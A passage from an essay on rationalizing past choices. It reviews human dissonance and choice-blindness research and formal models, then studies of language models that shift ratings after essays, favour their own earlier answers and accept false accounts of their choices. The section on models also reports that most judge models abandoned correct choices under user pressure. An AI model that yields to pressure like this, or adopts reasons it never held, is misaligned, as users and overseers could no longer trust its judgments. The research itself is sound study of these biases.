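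People forget most trivial choices within a few years, so a preference change that lasted that long would suggest that the effect doesn't depend on remembering the choice. Sharot's three-year follow-up, in which people rated the holiday destinations again, seemed to find such a change. As a control, people chose between other pairs on the return visit, after the final rating. This control is weak because those choices were made three years after the original ones. If people's tastes had drifted, the newer choices would match the final ratings better than the original ones did, so the control would contain too much false spread and could hide a real effect. If people chose more carelessly on the return visit, the control would contain too little, and the lasting effect would look bigger than it was. Izuma and Murayama add that the study reported a significant difference from the control for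 the immediate ratings but not for those taken three years later. The follow-up therefore gives little support to the view that preferences stay changed after people forget the choice.

### Whether putting reasons into words adds anything

People can also change their preferences by explaining them, even before they have chosen anything. In 1993, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to evaluate two kinds of poster and take one home. They told some people to think first about why they liked or disliked the posters. This group tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others and was less satisfied with it three weeks later.

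Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, even if those features had little to do with their original liking. They adjust their opinion to fit the reasons and choose accordingly. Later the original liking returns, and they regret the choice. On this explanation, reasons can change a preference without making the change last. The people in the study presumably did not keep their reasons in mind for three weeks, whereas an agent would find the same reason every time it read its log. The poster study doesn't show whether rereading the reasons would have made the new preference last or only prolonged a bad choice.

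The agent writes its reason after choosing, and people reason differently once they have committed themselves. In a 1989 study by Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people expected to justify their political views to someone else. Those who had not yet committed themselves, and did not know what their audience thought, considered several sides of an issue and anticipated objections. Those who had already stated a position mostly defended it. A reason written after committing is therefore likely to be one-sided, as when "Chose A for its price" leaves out B's speed. But defending a position one-sidedly need not make someone like it more.

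Induced-compliance experiments, such as Festinger and Carlsmith's with the dull tasks, test the second part of that question, whether defending a view changes it. Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that the students could refuse or simply told them to write. Festinger's theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinion more, because they cannot blame the essay on the experimenter.

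*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The main analysis included 3,822 of them, after the researchers applied exclusion rules they had fixed in advance. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each condition and found an implausibly large effect (d = 2.40). In most laboratories, students learned that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees, and had up to five minutes to write arguments for it. An experimenter reminded some of them that writing was voluntary and asked for their consent, and told others to begin. A third group, also reminded that writing was voluntary, wrote about other policies the university might look into.

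| | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, freedom stressed | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on other topics, freedom stressed | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Students whose freedom the experimenter had stressed felt freer than the other essay writers, but their opinions moved by about the same amount (effect size 0.02, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11). Writing in favour of the fee increase moved students about half a point further towards it than writing on other topics did (d = 0.31). The other half point of the essay writers' movement has some other cause, since students who wrote nothing about fees moved by nearly that much. Most students still firmly opposed the increase after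 writing in favour of it.

The results don't suggest that discomfort pushed students towards the policy either. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the others, as Festinger would expect. But among the essay writers who felt free, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to the policy. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the study to test the role of feelings, and discomfort might have changed students' opinions and then faded before they reported it. Strong opponents of the increase may also have found the essay more unpleasant and been harder to persuade.

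The simplest remaining explanation is self-persuasion. People who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for something may find some of them convincing, whether or not they chose to do it. Vaidis and colleagues consider this plausible and say their experiment cannot rule it out. They prefer not to explain the result by Bem's theory, because that theory involves no discomfort. A stronger reason to doubt Bem's theory is that an outside observer would learn more about a student's opinion from an essay she chose to write than from one she was told to write, yet both groups' opinions moved equally far.

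Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. Perhaps they felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case the experiment compared two groups that should both have changed. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that these ratings were higher than in most earlier work. But they found nine earlier studies with even higher ratings in the corresponding group, and the researchers who ran those studies had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory.

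Other critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. A student who strongly opposed the increase might have felt less free to argue for it and also been less willing to change her mind. Testing whether feeling free caused the change would take an experiment that lowered that feeling further than this one did.

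Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one of the procedures that support it. They also reviewed 104 essay experiments in which researchers had varied people's sense of choice. Apart from their own, these averaged about 17 people per condition, and none had registered its analysis plan in advance. An experiment would need 86 people per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. The small experiments that reported an effect of choice were therefore probably the favourable results from a larger number of studies, and Sleegers and colleagues' large experiment deserves more weight.

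### What a written note might add

In the multi-laboratory study, students who wrote because they were told to changed their attitudes as much as students who were given a choice. This is the most useful part of the result for the purchasing agent, because if freedom and discomfort were essential, one could argue that a program that follows instructions and feels nothing would be safe from this kind of change. An agent whose operator requires it to justify every purchase could be in a similar position to the students who were told to write, provided that composing a reason affects a program as it affects a student.

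The essay experiment cannot show whether writing down reasons adds to the effect of making a choice, because the only choice students made between the two ratings was whether to write. It also did not compare students who wrote arguments with students who only read them, so the effect might come from encountering the arguments rather than producing them. Strandberg's comparison of people who explained a false answer with people who only confirmed it comes closer to testing this, but none of them kept a note of their reasons to consult later.

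Salti's reminders recorded only that a person had chosen or rejected a place, not why, and the person read them in the same session as the choice. We therefore can't infer from the 0.64 points what people would have done if the label had read "you chose it for the beaches", or whether they would have begun to favour other places with good beaches.

None of these experiments gave people their own written reasons to read before a later choice. A researcher could do this with a blind choice, after which participants would be randomly assigned to write nothing, the option they had chosen, or the option and a reason. Weeks later, half of each group would read their notes, or a blank page, before everyone chose again from a set that included a new option, better on the quality named in the reason and worse on the others. If only the people who reread a reason moved towards the new option, the written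 reason would have changed how much they cared about that quality. If everyone who read a note went back to the old option, they would have learned from the note only which option to repeat.

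## When it is reasonable to adopt reasons for a past act

Suppose the purchasing agent reads "chose A for its price" and concludes that it cares about price. It may have discovered an aim it already had, or it may have persuaded itself to adopt one. Experiments show that people's preferences shift after a choice. Whether a shift is reasonable depends on what produced the choice and what the chooser still knows about it.

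### Cushman's argument

People who have just bet on a horse think it more likely to win than they did before, even though placing a bet reveals nothing about the horse. Cushman asks why evolution would have produced minds that make such an obvious error. He argues that the same process usually helps, because it lets people reason with information from the parts of the mind that do not reason. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article with short replies, several of which dispute a particular step in his argument.

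Cushman's argument starts from useful acts that nobody reasoned about. An infant that crawls to a high edge pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. People flip a light switch out of habit when they enter a room. His example of a social norm comes from Fiji, where pregnant and nursing women avoid certain kinds of seafood. Most of these foods are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but he says most mothers avoid them simply because of the taboo.

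The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer object that the mothers did have reasons. When the original researchers interviewed them, most said that the foods were dangerous to their babies, and many also mentioned social disapproval. This weakens the example but doesn't refute Cushman, because his theory predicts that mothers who follow the taboo will come to believe in the danger, and the interviews do not show whether the belief or the avoidance came first.

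Two philosophers, Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach, raise a harder problem about habits. They argue that when a habit works, the person already has the belief and the desire behind it. Someone who turns on a light knows that switches make light, and she wants light. When the habit misfires, as when she turns on the light in a sleeping baby's room, she admits the mistake. Either way, she has no belief or desire to invent. Cushman's article contains a partial answer. People can keep a habit after forgetting what taught it to them, much as someone can remember liking a restaurant but not what she ate. A habit can also suggest a new intermediate goal. A tennis player who always runs to the net after serving may work out that this catches her opponent off balance, and then make that a goal.

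Cushman claims that such acts carry information, because natural selection, learning from reward and cultural evolution all shape behaviour towards the end that reasoning also serves, which for him is biological fitness. He accepts that the argument fails for plain mistakes. If you want cookies and believe they are in the kitchen, but walk into the living room, you gain nothing by deciding that you never wanted cookies or that they must be in the living room, because that only spreads the error from your action to your beliefs.

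But the philosopher Jason D'Cruz points out that many rationalizations begin with wishful thinking. He imagines a scientist who ignores her colleagues' warnings that her research is unsound and decides that they cannot grasp her originality. He calls the claim that rationalization is beneficial on average an empirical conjecture. Cushman concedes that it sometimes does harm, but he expects people to discount obvious misfires, so that someone who jumps away from a rubber snake will not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. He leaves open how people tell a misfire from a useful act, though, and the scientist does not recognize her error.

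The purchasing agent faces the same difficulty. If its list of suppliers is alphabetical, taking the first one was an accident from which it can learn nothing. But if the software listed the most punctual suppliers first, taking the first one was useful, even though the agent had not reasoned about it.

### Reasoning backwards from an act

To get the information out of an act, Cushman proposes running ordinary reasoning in reverse, from what a person did to the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. He writes this as a form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

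P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

Here a is the act, d stands for desires and b for beliefs. P(d, b) is how probable those desires and beliefs were before anyone considered the act, and P(a | d, b) is how likely a person who had them would be to act that way. Multiplying the two and rescaling (∝ means "is proportional to") gives P(d, b | a), their probability given the act. Including P(d, b) makes far-fetched explanations less probable. A belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain recoiling from a snake just as well as a belief that they bite, but it was far less probable to begin with.

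Suppose the purchasing agent starts out 10 per cent confident that it puts price first and 90 per cent confident that it weighs price and speed equally. If it puts price first, it will certainly take A. If it weighs them equally, it will take A half the time. The probability that it puts price first and takes A is therefore 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the probability that it weighs them equally and takes A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. After taking A, the agent should be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18 per cent, confident that it puts price first. If it also knows that it breaks ties by list order and that A came first, it would have taken A in either case, so its confidence should stay at 10 per cent.

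So even on Cushman's formula, one purchase is weak evidence. The formula also works only for someone who considers every explanation fairly. In *Rationalization in the pejorative sense*, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel describe a woman, Dana, who gets $20 in change from a cashier who owes her $1. She tells herself that he once sold her a damp newspaper, and keeps the money. Self-interest guides her search for reasons but is not one of the reasons she gives herself. If someone refuted the newspaper argument, she would look for another.

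Finally, Cushman claims that adopting the inferred beliefs and desires improves later decisions. He argues that even when instincts and customs already produce the right acts, reasons help because they also apply to new situations. A mother who follows the taboo avoids certain fish during pregnancy and nursing, but one who believes that those fish are toxic will also keep them away from her baby and from sick people. He compares this to arithmetic, where people remember that 25 + 25 is 50 but have to work out 26 + 52. Memory is quick and the rule for adding is flexible, so being able to convert one kind of knowledge into the other is useful.

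The cognitive scientists Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think that people rationalize mainly to protect their reputations. They cite evidence that people feel less need to justify acts that nobody else sees. They also cite a 2000 study by Briley and colleagues, in which having to explain their decisions made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture approves of. Cushman accepts that reputation explains part of rationalization and considers his account compatible with theirs. Altay and Mercier disagree, arguing that if the purpose of rationalization were better planning, it should work just as well in private.

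Their evidence makes it doubtful that rationalization exists only to improve planning. But they treat rationalization as specific to humans, which would be hard to reconcile with the experiments on monkeys if they are sound.

Dahl and Waltzer point out that in Sharot's experiment with holiday destinations, people who believed they had chosen a place raised their rating of it by only about 0.08 points on a six-point scale. They conclude that rationalization is rare and occurs mostly between comparable options. They may well be right, but the experiment paired destinations that each person had rated equally, and 0.08 points is enough to break a tie.

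### Justifying a past mistake

Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, offer an economic model that does not assume rationalization is useful. A person makes a choice, learns how things turned out, and then makes a second choice. At that point she picks both an action and a set of preferences with which to justify what she has done, so as to maximize:

(1 − γ) × u(a₁, a₂, s) + γ × [v(a₁, a₂, s) − best v]

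The first and second actions are a₁ and a₂, and s is the state of the world that she discovers between them. Her actual preferences are u, or material utility. The preferences she adopts as a justification are v, which can be any plausible preferences, including u. "Best v" is the highest score, according to v, that she could have achieved if she had known s from the beginning. The part in brackets is therefore zero if her actions were the best possible according to v, and negative otherwise. It measures the regret she would feel if v were her real preferences. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about avoiding that regret.

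Their main example comes from the economist Richard Thaler. Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away, and there is a snowstorm on the day of the game. Suppose seeing the game is worth $180 to him and avoiding the drive through the snow is worth $200. To justify buying the ticket, he can change only his opinion of how much the game is worth.

| | Stay at home | Drive to the game |
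|---|---|---|
| Material utility | −100 | 180 − 200 − 100 = −120 |
| Value of the game that best justifies his actions | 300 or less | 300 or more |
| Regret under that justification | −100 | 0 |
| Total | −100 | −120 × (1 − γ) |

If Bob stays at home, no opinion about basketball can make buying the ticket look right. If he goes and persuades himself that the game is worth 300, both buying the ticket and going look right. If he doesn't care about justifying his decisions (γ = 0), he stays at home, because staying gives him −100 and going gives him −120. When γ is 1/4, going gives him −90, so he drives through the storm. He goes whenever γ is above 1/6.

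The model also predicts when people will not rationalize. If the ticket had been free, Bob would stay at home, because he would have no mistake to justify. This would be true even if he had also lost $100 on an unusually high utility bill, since he never chose to lose that money. If he had paid $100 for a financial option, and exercising it in a snowstorm would lose him another $20, he would let it lapse, because no plausible preferences make losing $120 better than losing $100.

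If A and B are equally good, the purchasing agent made no mistake in ordering from A, and the model predicts no rationalization. Distortion starts only when the agent finds out that it chose badly.

Eyster and colleagues show that someone who faces the same decision twice will stay too close to the first choice. Suppose the agent orders 100 boxes, learns that the factory needed only 60, and must order again for a month with the same needs. An error costs the square of the number of boxes by which the order is wrong, so ordering 10 too many costs 100. In this example, γ is 0.4, and the material cost of the first order is left out because the agent can no longer change it.

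- If it orders 60, the second order costs nothing, but the best justification is that 80 was the right number both times. Each order is then 20 off, and the total penalty is 0.4 × (400 + 400) = 320.
- If it orders 70, it can claim that 85 was right both times. The total penalty is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (225 + 225) = 240.

No other order does better than 70. An agent that simply learned from the sales figures would order 60. Eyster and colleagues cite a similar effect in an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann (2018), where people who had already reported an estimate gave later estimates biased towards it.

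Letting past costs influence a decision can be sensible. Someone who has forgotten why she bought a ticket might reason that she must have wanted it badly to pay so much. That inference is sound only if she knew the price when she decided to buy. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave an unexpected discount to people who had already said they wanted a season ticket, so the price they paid was not evidence of how much they had wanted it. The price still affected their later behaviour.

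Guenzel's 2021 study of company takeovers also fits the rationalization model. When events after the decision made a takeover more expensive, the buyer became less willing to sell the acquired company later, but this effect was much weaker if the chief executive responsible had left. Other studies have found no effect of past costs.

### What a remembered choice is worth

A careful learner should change an estimate only as far as the evidence supports. Suppose again that a woman rated two items 7, and that each is worth either 6 or 8 to her. She now remembers only the two ratings and that she chose the first item.

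If she chose the item with the higher true value and a coin only broke ties, the first item is worth 7.5 on average and the second 6.5, as before. If a coin settled the choice regardless of value, both are still worth 7 on average. If she thinks both histories are equally likely, she should average the two estimates, which gives 7.25 for the first item and 6.75 for the second. Remembering that she took the first item doesn't help her tell which happened, because she was equally likely to take it either way.

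If she instead commits to the first item, both estimates stay at 7 and she keeps it only to avoid the nuisance of exchanging it. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who hold the action-based view of dissonance, argue that committing fully to a decision is often useful even if the alternative was slightly better.

Commitments to other people can matter too. Altay and Mercier suggest that someone who gives a reason for an act also promises to keep acting on that reason, and loses credibility if she doesn't. An owner who reads "chose A for its price" may plan on the agent buying cheaply next month. The agent then has a reason to warn the owner before it changes course, but no reason to believe that price matters more than it did.

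Someone who rationalizes changes their estimates, or the weights behind them, because the change would make the past choice look right. Bob had to raise his estimate of the game's value from 180 to 300, though nothing he had learned about basketball supported the increase. If the ticket had cost $150, he would have had to raise it to 350.

One way to distinguish learning, commitment and rationalization is to reveal that a coin settled the choice. If the woman was learning, her estimates should return to 7 and 7. If she had only committed herself, her estimates don't change, and she keeps the item as long as exchanging it is a nuisance. If she was rationalizing, she may keep her estimate of 7.5 and look for another reason, as Dana would.

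A person or a program can also go wrong by learning from the same choice more than once. Suppose the woman knows that her choice tracked true value. She correctly estimates a gap of 1 between the items and writes the new values in her notebook, but leaves the original entry, "chose the first item". If she reads both a month later and treats the entry as new evidence, she will revise her estimates again.

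Before she chose, there was a 1/2 chance that the items were worth the same and a 1/4 chance that the first was better. Choosing the first item halves the weight on "the same", because if the items were worth the same, a coin would have had to land the right way for her to choose it. The weight on "the first is better" doesn't change, so the two possibilities are now equally likely. Each time she counts the entry again, she halves the weight on "the same", as if another coin had landed the same way.

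| Times she counts the entry | Chance that the first item is better | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 1.996 |

After n readings, the estimated gap is 2/(1 + 2¹⁻ⁿ), which approaches 2, the largest possible gap, as n grows. She becomes almost certain that the first item is worth 8 and the second 6, though she has learned nothing since the first reading.

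This happens even if she has some initial doubt. If she treats each reading as a separate choice that a coin might have settled, her estimated gap grows from 0.5 to 0.89 to 1.18. It stays at zero only if she is sure that a coin settled the choice. She can easily avoid the mistake if the notebook shows which entries her estimates already include.

### When a past choice is evidence about one's values

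A past choice is evidence about a person's values only if she would probably have chosen differently with different values. Choices based on a comparison of price and speed meet this condition, as do choices made from a habit shaped by years of reward. Choices determined by alphabetical order do not, and neither do choices between the strings of nonsense letters in Sharot's experiment.

The choice must also have drawn on something the chooser has since lost. If the purchasing agent can look up the same prices and delivery times and judge them as well as it did before, its old decision adds nothing to what it can work out now. The old decision would be informative if, say, the agent had read customer reviews of both suppliers and kept no copy. Cushman's reply about forgotten habits is most convincing in cases like this.

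Even an informative choice may reveal the wrong values. Cushman compares people to Jason Bourne, a film assassin who has lost his memory and infers who he is from what he can do. Bourne can learn a lot from his reflexes about the aims of the agency that trained him, but he might not endorse those aims. Cushman similarly concedes that rationalization improves desires only in the sense of serving biological fitness, and he leaves it to philosophers to say whether that is the improvement they want. For the purchasing agent, the owner's aims are what matter, and the owner may have changed them since the first order.

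An agent's stated reason for a choice needs evidence beyond the choice itself. Choosing supplier A over supplier B is some evidence that the agent was influenced by any feature that favours A, such as its price, its packaging or its place in the list. A note that the agent chose A "for its price" helps identify the cause only if the agent had some access to that cause when it wrote the note, and choice-blindness experiments show that people fluently give reasons without such access. A mistake about the reason can also do more damage than a mistake about the supplier, because A is as good as B, but giving price too much weight would favour supplier C, which is worse.

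Finally, repeated choices add evidence only if the agent makes each one afresh. If the agent compares the suppliers three times without consulting its log and chooses A every time, it has more evidence that A is superior than one purchase would provide. If it orders from A the second and third times because A is in the log, the three log entries provide no more evidence than the first one alone.

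## Language models and choices attributed to them

A language model has access to its past only through the text in its input, so some experiments are easier to run on models than on people. A researcher can show a model a choice it never made, hide one it did make, or run the same conversation twice with one line changed. Since 2025, several groups have used these methods to test whether models adjust their opinions to fit what they appear to have done.

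### The Putin essays

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran an induced-compliance experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the 150 conversations of their first study, the model wrote 50 essays favourable to Vladimir Putin, 50 unfavourable to him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. When requesting an essay on Putin, the researchers told the model that it could choose which kind to write but that one kind would be more useful. They then announced an unrelated task and asked the model to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. It rated Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic record and vision on seven-point scales.

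After a favourable essay, the ratings were 1.04 standard deviations above the average of all the conversations. They were 1.03 below it after an unfavourable essay and almost exactly average after the statistics essay.

A simple explanation is that a model predicts each word from the words before it, so a conversation that contains a page of praise for Putin is likely to continue favourably. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect, after the text that a model can take in at once. They reasoned that this effect would be the same whether or not the model had chosen the essay, so they ran a second study of 900 conversations. In half of these, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay.

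| Essay | Ordered: mean rating | Ordered: effect size (d) | Free to choose: mean rating | Free to choose: effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.846 | 2.01 | 1.241 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | | 0.005 | |
| Unfavourable | −0.913 | 1.37 | −1.081 | 1.83 |

The effect sizes compare each group with the statistics essays written under the same instructions. Favourable essays raised the rating by 0.95 when ordered and 1.24 when chosen, and unfavourable essays lowered it by 0.81 when ordered and 1.09 when chosen. About three quarters of the shift therefore appeared without any choice.

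Lehr and colleagues focused on the other quarter. They considered whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice and was then more persuaded by them. To check, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate the 600 Putin essays on four measures of quality and positivity. Adjusting for these scores hardly reduced the effect of choice. Psychologists usually explain this effect in people by their sense of having acted freely, so Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self.

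The human evidence supports this argument less than it seems to. Lehr and colleagues describe a large shift without choice as unusual in people, but in the largest study, an experiment across 39 laboratories, students who were told to write changed their minds as much as students who felt free to refuse. GPT-4o behaved more like the students in textbooks than like the students in that study, possibly because a model learns about people mostly from text, and a great deal of text describes dissonance experiments.

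The two sets of instructions differed in more than whether GPT-4o could choose. When it could, the researchers also told it that they already had more essays of one kind and would find the other more useful, which is typical wording in dissonance experiments. This wording might itself have affected the ratings.

### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

In August 2025 the journal that had published the study printed a critical letter by Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that everything a model does depends on the text in its context window, so context cannot be an alternative to some other explanation. In their view, researchers need to explain why this particular text has this effect. They add that models often react strongly to arbitrary changes in wording, and no one proposes on that basis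 that models have a self.

Cummins and colleagues then repeated the first study three times. In each repeat, either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user's message supplied it. They ran one repeat in the ordinary chat interface and another through the API. In the last, they put the whole exchange into a single message, with labels showing who had written what. The ratings moved towards the essay's position every time, even when the model had not written it.

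This is strong evidence against interpreting the first study's result as a response to the model's own act, since a model given someone else's essay has taken no action to be consistent with. It does not explain the second study's result, because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between chosen and ordered essays. An essay could shift ratings regardless of who wrote it, and shift them further when the model had apparently chosen to write it.

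In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues restate both findings and say that new data invalidate the letter's claim about the evidence. They also reject the charge that they treated the model as human, since they had written only that it mimics dissonance and had said their results did not show sentience.

A test could separate the two positions by keeping the essay fixed and changing only whether the prompt presents it as the model's free choice, as an order the model followed, or as the user's work. If the ratings were the same in all three cases, the choice effect would have to come from some other difference between the prompts. If they differed, the model would be responding to information about who did what, which would matter for an agent with a log whether or not it amounted to a self.

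### Favouring one's own earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London ran a test of this kind with answers much shorter than essays. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it answer again. In half the trials the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

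| Advice | Changed its answer when the first answer was hidden | Changed its answer when the first answer was visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Opposed the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Agreed with the first answer | almost never | 0% |

(The 12 per cent is what the reported average of 32.5 per cent for all the hidden trials implies.)

The researchers asked the model every question under every condition, so differences in its knowledge of the cities cannot explain the gap. Showing the model its earlier answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The question and the model's knowledge had not changed, and the earlier answer added no new information, so the increase was the same mistake the woman made when she counted her notebook entry twice.

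In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the false answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when it saw its own answer. So it was not simply copying the answer it saw, and could reject a false one when the correct answer was easy to check. A purchasing agent comparing two equally good suppliers has no correct answer to check against.

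Attribution also mattered. When the researchers presented the first answer as another model's, Gemma changed it about as often whether the answer was visible or hidden (31.3 and 33.2 per cent). This seems to conflict with Cummins and colleagues' result, but an essay contains arguments that can influence a rating whoever wrote them, while the letter "b" conveys only that the model chose it.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, also kept their answers more often when they could see them. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B moved 2.6 times as far in response to opposing advice as an ideal reasoner would have and gave supporting advice roughly the right weight, so these models are not stubborn in general.

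Questions about latitude have right answers, so these results concern belief. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring liking. It tests whether models remember a chosen option as having more good features than a rejected one. The gap, where zero means no bias, was 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Qwen3-235B and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and Risen's objection applies here too, since part of the gap may reflect whatever led the models to choose those options.

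Zhuang and colleagues removed most of the bias by training the models further on 2,500 examples. Some examples asked the model to assess the same feature twice, once in a chosen option and once in a rejected one. Others required it to answer from the stated facts. The gap fell to 0.01 for GPT-4o and slightly past zero, to −0.07, for GPT-4o-mini. Prompts were less reliable. One prompt used counterfactuals, a technique from work on social bias, and raised the gap to 0.40 for Qwen3-235B and 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1.

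### Annotators who defend the wrong answer

Companies often train language models on human comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used the Lund group's method to test how well annotators know their own choices.

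Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers. After ten of the comparisons, they saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times out of ten, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or whether they had chosen A or B, so they had to rely on their memory of the text.

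Participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches and missed the other 91 per cent. Thirty-nine of the 50 objected to none. The miss rate is close to the 87 per cent that Johansson and colleagues found at first with faces, but people who missed a switch did not always defend the wrong answer.

| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 switches |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9.0% |
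| Details of the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the switched answer | 21.0% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

Only about one justification in five clearly fitted the false choice. For example, one participant had picked an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the switch, the page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The people who described their original choice seem to have remembered part of it without noticing that the page was wrong, or they may have written the justification without reading the page. Language models sorted the justifications into these groups, and Wu reports checking all of them by hand.

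Afterwards, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Nine people who had never objected described it in the final questionnaire. Some may have noticed at the time and decided it was not worth mentioning, so 91 per cent probably overestimates how often people were unaware.

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 training pairs. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average difference in score between better and worse answers halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong. For one with 2 billion, it halved at about 33 per cent. The rate at which the reward model ranks new pairs as the annotators did, which is the usual check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when a tenth of the labels were wrong. Swapping the answers in the 30 per cent of pairs with the closest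 scores almost destroyed the signal, while doing so in the 30 per cent with the clearest differences left it largely intact.

The second experiment does not follow directly from the first, because Wu's annotators made their picks before the switch and a real project would have recorded those picks correctly. The switch shows that people can lose track of a choice between unfamiliar texts, but not how many labels are wrong in practice. The result about close pairs is more relevant to the purchasing agent. Retraining could turn the agent's accidental choices into a lasting preference, and mistakes about near ties would be both the hardest to notice and the most harmful.

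### Models told that they had chosen otherwise

Some companies use language models instead of people to compare answers, so Wu gave fifteen models from eight companies a similar test with 200 pairs. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each model first picked an answer and explained why. In the main condition, when a model had picked B, Wu replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made A stronger. A control condition used the same words with the correct letter. In a third condition, Wu acknowledged the model's real choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider.

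| What the user did | How often the models went along with it |
|---|---|
| Calmly named the wrong choice, with the model's reasons still in the input | At most 1.5% in nine models, 4.1% to 33.0% in the other six |
| Calmly named the wrong choice, with only the bare choice in the input | Significantly more often than with reasons in four models; still almost never in six |
| Named the right choice but pressed the model to change it | Median of 91.4% across thirteen models |

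The third row leaves out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, because a programming error had combined the pressure with a false account of their choices.

In an earlier trial run, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 99 of 100 false accounts. In the one it accepted, it had first called response A unhelpful and repetitive. When Wu said that it had preferred A, it agreed and explained that A was stronger because it directly addressed the user's request. People similarly praised the dark hair of a woman they had not chosen, but the model's original opinion was still in the conversation.

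The largest change came when Wu removed the reasons from the input. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5 per cent of the false accounts when its input included its reasons, and 51.7 per cent when it included only the letter it had picked. The letter alone was enough to show that Wu's message was false. An explanation makes the contradiction harder to overlook, since it may state the choice several times and list the faults of the other answer. Writing the explanation may also have made the model more committed to its choice. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

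Wu concludes that many models compare the user's claim with their earlier text instead of monitoring themselves. That is a fair criticism of a judge that is supposed to monitor itself, but an agent with a log only needs to check claims against a reliable record. If someone at the factory misremembers the last order, the entry "chose A for its price" could help the agent correct them. But an agent that trusts its notes enough to reject a false account of its choice might also trust a wrong reason recorded there and reject the true one, such as "you only took A because it was first in the list."

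Models accepted false accounts more often when their preference was weak, but Wu measured weakness indirectly, counting a preference as weak if human annotators had preferred the other answer. A model's preference can differ from people's and still be strong. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply accepted the false account, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with it on 95.8 per cent of trials.

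### Continuing a text, yielding to a user and changing a preference

In all these experiments a model ends up agreeing to something, but for different reasons. Suppose the purchasing agent rates A above B after reading a long note in praise of A's prices. The agent may only be continuing a text that already leans towards A. If so, the rating should shift no matter who wrote the note, as it did in the repeats by Cummins and colleagues, and a longer and more one-sided note should shift it further. Continuing the text in this way probably explains most of the shift in the Putin study.

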